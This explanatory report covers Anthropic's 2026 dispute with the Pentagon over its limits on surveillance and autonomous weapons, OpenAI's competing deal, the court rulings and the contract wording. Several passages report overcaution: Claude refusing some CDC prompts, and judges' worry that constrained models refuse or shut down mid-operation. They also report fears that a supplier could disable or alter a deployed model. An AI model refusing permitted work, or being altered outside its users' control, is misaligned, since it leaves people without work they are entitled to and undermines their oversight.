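# OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon deal and Anthropic's red lines on surveillance and weapons

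## How Anthropic was cut off and OpenAI signed a deal

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The same night, Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to supply AI for the classified systems of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War. The Pentagon had spent months pressing Anthropic to let the military use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic accepted most of that demand but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire with no human involved. OpenAI agreed to any lawful use and said that its own deal ruled out the same two uses.

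Both companies call these limits red lines, meaning uses that an AI company says it will not permit for any customer. Mass domestic surveillance is large-scale monitoring of people in the United States, though US law has no standard definition of the phrase. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. The Pentagon wanted its contracts with AI suppliers to include an "all lawful purposes" clause, which officials also word as "any lawful use". It would let the government use a model for anything the law allows.

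Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the Pentagon's position. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei and Altman had once worked together at OpenAI.

### The 2025 contracts and Claude's head start

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not guarantee that amount. The office wanted "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

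Anthropic started ahead of the other three companies. It had supported the military on classified networks since June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed part of this lead to Amazon, whose partnership with the intelligence agencies began in 2013 and allowed classified material to be handled in its cloud. In February 2026, Claude was still the only AI model used in the military's classified systems.

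Much of the firm evidence about Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which set out the undisputed facts in the company's later lawsuit. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, through the platforms of partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. Anthropic attached a usage policy, a list of conditions that the customer accepts. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic's two red lines, and it was the Pentagon that asked for a change.

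### The January memo and the Venezuela raid

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Semafor reported that Amodei and Michael met in December. From December 4, they exchanged emails and draft contract language.

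On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. His AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) directed the under secretary for acquisition to add standard "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days, by July 8. Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he told his commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In a speech the same month, he attacked AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with his thinking who said he had Anthropic in mind.

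Between the opening of the talks and the memo, on January 3, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. They used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose military software runs on Claude. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on February 15, an unnamed senior administration official said an Anthropic executive had called a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. The official took the question to imply disapproval, since there had been shooting. An Anthropic spokesperson flatly denied this, saying the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

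Michael later gave the Pentagon's version on the record. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) summarizes a March 6 podcast on which he recalled his alarm that some guardrail or refusal might stop the software in the middle of the next such fight. He told Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders had what Michael called a "whoa moment" about depending on one supplier with no alternative. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine.

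Michael said in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. The U.S. District Court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence for the job, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael pointed to no attempt by Anthropic to stop it. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use. There is decent evidence that the executive raised a question, but the claim that it was an objection rests on one side's reading of its tone.

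The Wall Street Journal also reported in mid-February that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, and the story inflamed existing tensions, according to the New York Times explainer *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). By then the Pentagon was openly considering cutting ties with Anthropic. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government work.

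### From the ultimatum to the ban, February 24 to 27

Hegseth met with Amodei at the Pentagon on Tuesday, February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

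If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from Pentagon systems and from contractors' Pentagon work. The government had never publicly applied it to an American company. As an alternative, Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act, under which he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

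New York Times reporters Frenkel, Metz and Barnes drew on a dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the negotiations for *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*. They reported that Altman called Michael on Wednesday about a deal for OpenAI and that the two had a rough framework within a day. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and obtained the right to build technical guardrails into its systems, according to their account. Altman had said publicly that same week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, as The Decoder noted in *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

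Anthropic turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei (2026) wrote on Thursday in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defended the exception for mass domestic surveillance by calling such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and arguing that the law has fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of a person's whole life. He defended the exception for fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense and said Anthropic had offered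 to help with the research. He also promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. Michael responded on social media that night, calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though those that depended on it, like the Pentagon, had six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced a wider ban, under which no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied that evening that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the wider ban, and that it would fight any designation in court.

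### The talks that failed that afternoon

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides were still negotiating when the posts went up, citing a person familiar with the talks and an X post by Michael. The details of what they were negotiating come mostly from unnamed sources.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the phrase "as appropriate". According to a single source familiar with the negotiations in The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon's drafts promised not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but qualified those promises with phrases like this one. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, attributes one example to Michael, in which the Pentagon undertook to ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the AI system, "as appropriate".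 Anthropic's lawyers saw the phrase as a loophole because the Pentagon could decide for itself when an override was appropriate. The Atlantic's source said Anthropic heard on Friday morning that Hegseth's team would remove the qualifying words.

The remaining issue was bulk data. People briefed on the call told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In exchange, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. A source for Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* gave much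 the same account and also listed financial records bought from data brokers.

Michael gave the anonymous accounts some support on the record when he said in an interview carried by The Republic that Anthropic had not wanted the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people" with Claude. Anthropic has disputed parts of his version of the talks and says the protections it sought were narrow.

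Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have been closer to agreement on weapons. One proposal would have kept Claude in cloud data centers and off the "edge", meaning the device or weapon itself. Anthropic considered this but turned it down because a drone can take instructions from a distant data center over a network, The Decoder reported, citing the Atlantic's account.

People on both sides told the New York Times that the two sides were only a few words apart on surveillance. Minutes before the deadline, Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call. Anthropic's executives said he was in a meeting and needed more time, and Hegseth's post followed.

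### OpenAI's announcement and the formal designation

At 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone with Michael, finishing OpenAI's terms. He then announced the agreement on X, and Hegseth reposted the announcement. xAI had signed its own classified deal earlier. Jeremy Lewin, the administration's senior official for foreign assistance, said that both OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). OpenAI has said only that it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the deal. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law kept it from comparing terms with Anthropic.

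OpenAI published its case the next day, February 28, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed Anthropic's two red lines and a third, against using OpenAI's models for high-stakes automated decisions. It said the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Besides the contract wording, it pointed to cloud-only deployment, its own security-cleared staff working alongside the government, and its control of the safety stack (the technical protections around a model in use, made up of refusals learned in training, classifiers that flag or block requests, and monitoring). OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. On March 2 it announced an amendment to the agreement.

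The paperwork against Anthropic came after its punishment was announced. Michael's four-page memo setting out the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Its legal effect was narrower than Hegseth's post, excluding Anthropic only from supplying products or services for procurements that involve national security systems. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

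Also on March 4, the press obtained an internal message that Amodei had sent his staff on the day of the ban, dismissing OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He apologized for its tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he also said that he would challenge the designation in court and that he had been having productive conversations with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on March 5 that he had resumed negotiations with Michael. But that same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense companies. Anthropic sued on March 9.

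Meanwhile, the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war on Iran. On the March 6 podcast, Michael said he needed "redundancy" and wanted all the AI companies as suppliers on identical terms.

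## Anthropic and the Pentagon on who may limit lawful military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the military, not its suppliers, makes military decisions. Amodei said so in his public refusal on February 26 and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. They disagreed about the terms of sale. Anthropic believed it could sell Claude to the Pentagon for almost all uses but decline two, even where they were lawful. The Pentagon believed that a supplier that did this was taking over a decision that belonged to the government.

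### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Amodei explained the limit on weapons in emails to Michael that later came before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Models like Claude learn from large amounts of text, and their answers can depart from what their developers intended or repeat bad judgments in that text. The danger grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. Judge Gregory Katsas described how this could happen in combat in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits. Claude could classify an object as a military target, determine that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike. Anthropic concluded from its own training and testing that Claude could not do this reliably. That conclusion was about the models of early 2026 and will become less applicable as models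 improve.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is different, because the worry is mainly that Claude would do it well. An agency that buys the phone locations of millions of people has traditionally needed analysts to interpret them, and it never had enough analysts to study everyone. A model removes that limit without anyone breaking a law, which is why Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind. He also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

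Anthropic gave two justifications for setting these limits itself. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that its proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. The company also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The first justification, a manufacturer's warning about its product, suits the weapons limit. The surveillance limit rests more on the second, which is a matter of conscience. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. It can still argue that any seller may turn down work.

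Anthropic has no general objection to AI in war, and its limits allow many military uses. In June 2026 Amodei discussed a strike on a school in Minab during the war on Iran, which killed about 120 children by Newsweek's account. He said he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, but that any use of it there would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. He said a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A model can therefore help choose targets, and even contribute to a terrible mistake, without being a fully autonomous weapon as Anthropic uses the term.

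### Why the Pentagon would not accept them

Hegseth made the Pentagon's case in his February 27 post. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Insults aside, the argument is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a weapon or a method of surveillance, but neither has any say in Anthropic's usage policy. If every AI supplier wrote its own exceptions, commanders would have to follow several companies' rules as well as the law.

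Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a more measured version of the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses of its technology" when the military depends on that supplier, because this creates uncertainty in operations.

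In his March 2 memo, Michael focused on that uncertainty, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, who voiced the same fear in court, that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the military expected. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If accurate, that would explain his alarm. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

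Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic refuted the fear of a remote shutdown by showing that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. By August the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

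A smaller worry is that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and those refusals stay in the model wherever it is used. Katsas gave weight to this, noting that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Before Lin, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle would matter far more. Yet Anthropic's two red lines were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, so deleting them would not have removed any trained refusals. The Pentagon could still fear that a supplier that disliked its plans might train the next model differently. That worry is about trust,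 which the government ended up relying on in its argument before Lin.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic was guarding against things that would not happen. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The statement on weapons is one of intent, which a later secretary could change. The statement on surveillance mostly does not address Anthropic's concern about the analysis of purchased data, which is legal. Michael was still asking for access to such data on the last afternoon of the talks. Parnell and Amodei seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance", and neither was plainly wrong because the term has no standard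 definition in US law.

### Two designations in two courts

Anthropic's lawsuits challenged the penalty for its refusal and did not settle which side had the better argument about military AI. Hegseth had signed two designation letters on the same day, as the law firm Jones Walker explained. The first relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law specific to the Pentagon, and the second on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across federal purchasing. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to challenge the second letter there. It took the first letter to Lin, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors.

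| | § 3252 designation | 2018 law designation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

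Lin ruled first, granting a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the government's measures while the case went on. She found that the measures were probably retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. By then the government had already given up much of what Hegseth announced on X. The law firm Wiley listed the government's concessions in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and the § 3252 designation did not stop them from using it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system.

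In her final ruling on August 27, Lin went further and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper hearing before imposing the penalties. She also found that the company did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which Congress wrote with hostile outsiders in mind, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

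The government's conduct badly hurt its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to deploy it. These actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Cathy Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt reported that Lin issued a permanent injunction and canceled the designation. Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and some claims against individual agencies.

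The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer filed the only outside brief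 for the Pentagon.

On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

### What it means to "manipulate" a product

The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate." Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk is the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic had not sabotaged anything and had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, so the designation could stand only if conduct like that counted as manipulation.

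The majority held that it did, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the law applied because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic controls what Claude will do and declines to allow some uses.

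Henderson concluded from the wording of the same list and the law's history in Congress that the list covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, it does not cover a company that openly enforces its terms. She also pointed out that under the majority's definition, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one.

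The statute's text partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had enemies in mind, and a catch-all phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and it wrote "any person" where § 3252 has "an adversary". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome, but its practical worry is sound. Software suppliers routinely limit how customers may use their products, and on the majority's reading an ordinary license term could count as a national security risk.

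### Where the rulings conflict

The two laws are worded differently, so a court can find that Anthropic is a supply chain risk under one and not the other. A trial judge in California also does not have to follow the appeals court in Washington. Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 letter, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the other letter in force, which is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon.

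The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's answer, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the speech, was the cause. Lin put more weight on the government's own explanation, a memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and gave this as one reason the risk had grown.

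Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains much less well why the Treasury had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Those wider measures were at issue in Lin's court but not in the D.C. Circuit, which may partly explain the difference. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she would have struck down the designation under the 2018 law alone.

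The judges also split over procedure. The 2018 law requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but it lets an agency delay both for urgent national security reasons. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Lin applied the Fifth Amendment to the measures in her case and found that the government had shown no urgency that could justify acting before giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

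Neither court decided whether Anthropic's red lines were wise. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit majority left the president and the defense secretary to balance the competing risks. On either court's view, Anthropic could refuse the clause, and the Pentagon could then stop buying from it. The courts differed over how much more the government could do to a company that refuses.

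### After the rulings

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

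A win would restore Anthropic's eligibility but not necessarily its place in the Pentagon's systems. On May 1 the Pentagon made "any lawful use" deals with other AI companies. In September Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June addressed the danger Michael had described in March by requiring AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The rule also applies to the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

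## Whether OpenAI's contract wording keeps the same red lines

When Altman announced OpenAI's deal on February 27, he said two of the company's main safety principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". In the post, quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he wrote that the Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy" and that the agreement contained both. The next day OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as those made by "social credit" systems, which score people on their behavior.

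Altman's phrase about force is looser than Anthropic's limit. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, whereas Anthropic wanted a person involved in the decision to attack. The rest of the comparison depends on the wording of OpenAI's contract, which is not fully public. OpenAI has published excerpts, and the Pentagon released a partly redacted copy of the February 27 version in September, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Anthropic has not published its contract either, so the comparison relies on press accounts of its terms.

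### "All lawful purposes"

The first sentence of the contract wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Earlier in February, OpenAI had agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon was asking for similar wording, "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, took the phrase to mean that the company could impose no restrictions of its own, "either for moral or technical reasons".

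The limits that follow the permission mostly refer to existing law and policy. Lewin, the official who said OpenAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic rejected, defended this design in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. He argued that because laws come from the democratic system, a contract that refers to them leaves the hard questions to that system. He said Anthropic's limits would instead have depended on how one company and its chief executive interpreted them.

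In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the same difference and is troubled by it. She argues that if a limit just refers to the law, the government interprets it first, often alone, and a contractor that disagrees can usually only dispute the interpretation afterward.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that critics who did not trust the government to interpret the law properly had no reason to think it would respect Anthropic's red lines in a contract. This is a good answer to people who fear that the Pentagon will break the rules, but Anthropic was mainly worried about surveillance that is already legal. The Pentagon could carry out such surveillance without breaking a promise to obey the law, so a contract would have to ban it specifically to make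 it a breach.

### The February surveillance clause

The February wording requires any handling of "private information" for intelligence to comply with a list of authorities. One is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. Another is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which regulates the collection of foreign intelligence, partly through a secret court. The list also includes Executive Order 12333, a long-standing presidential order that lets agencies collect communications outside the United States. These can include messages to and from Americans, which intelligence lawyers call incidental collection when the agency was targeting someone else. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) cites Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who argued that the reference to this order meant the contract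 did allow domestic surveillance.

An agency can follow every authority on the list and still buy Americans' data. Courts have long held that people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give a company, and most phone apps collect such information. In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before demanding location records from phone carriers, but the courts have not settled whether an agency needs one to buy data from a broker. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that current law does not restrict such purchases or the use of AI to analyze them.

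Pentagon agencies already buy personal data. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data. A declassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that purchased data could be used to "identify every person who attended a protest".

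The clause prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, asked about "slightly constrained" monitoring of private information and unconstrained monitoring of public information, both of which the clause appears to allow. Transformer doubted that the Defense Intelligence Agency would consider data "private" if anyone can buy it. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" also ties the ban to the same authorities that permit such purchases.

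OpenAI's staff read the clause as much stronger. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data from brokers. Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze such data at scale, but its agencies' own statements contradict this. She conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying datasets, but said the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use. Neither she nor Barak identified the clause that did so. Barak said OpenAI and the Pentagon shared his interpretation, and a court might give that some weight. Still, the critics had the better argument based on the text published in February.

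### What the March 2 amendment added

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott by ChatGPT users helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash rather than a formal legal review. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he told his employees. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". When Axios published its story, the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

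The first new sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other laws. In the second, the Pentagon understands this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

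The new reference to commercially acquired information is an improvement. The February clause covered only "private information", and Axios noted that this would have left purchased location, browsing and financial records available. The new sentences also omit the word "unconstrained" and are not limited to mass surveillance.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that the amendment seemed an improvement "if executed in good faith". He added that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law. Carson co-founded a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that Anthropic partly funds, so he had little reason to flatter OpenAI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had criticized the February text, also saw a significant improvement, but he could not understand why the Pentagon would accept this language days after punishing Anthropic for requesting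 something very similar. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon reads the new wording more narrowly than OpenAI does.

The contract's wording could allow surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could make the prohibition ineffective, because the published text does not define domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was only a by-product of another task. There is a precedent for this kind of argument. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. He answered no, then added "not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the NSA did so routinely. This loophole matters most for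 communications that agencies gather abroad. It is harder to use for purchased data, because an analyst who searches a file of Americans' phone locations is doing so on purpose.

"The Department understands" is an odd phrase for a contract. Carson suggested that a government lawyer would find it weaker than a plain statement that the limitation prohibits these things. Another lawyer, whose informal view thezvi published, thought it might help OpenAI in court as evidence of what both sides meant. It seems likely to help somewhat, since it would make it awkward for the Pentagon to argue later that purchased data was never included. The same lawyer was more worried about the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", because those laws can change. Tillipman thinks that phrase may make the whole ban depend on the government's view of what the law already prohibits.

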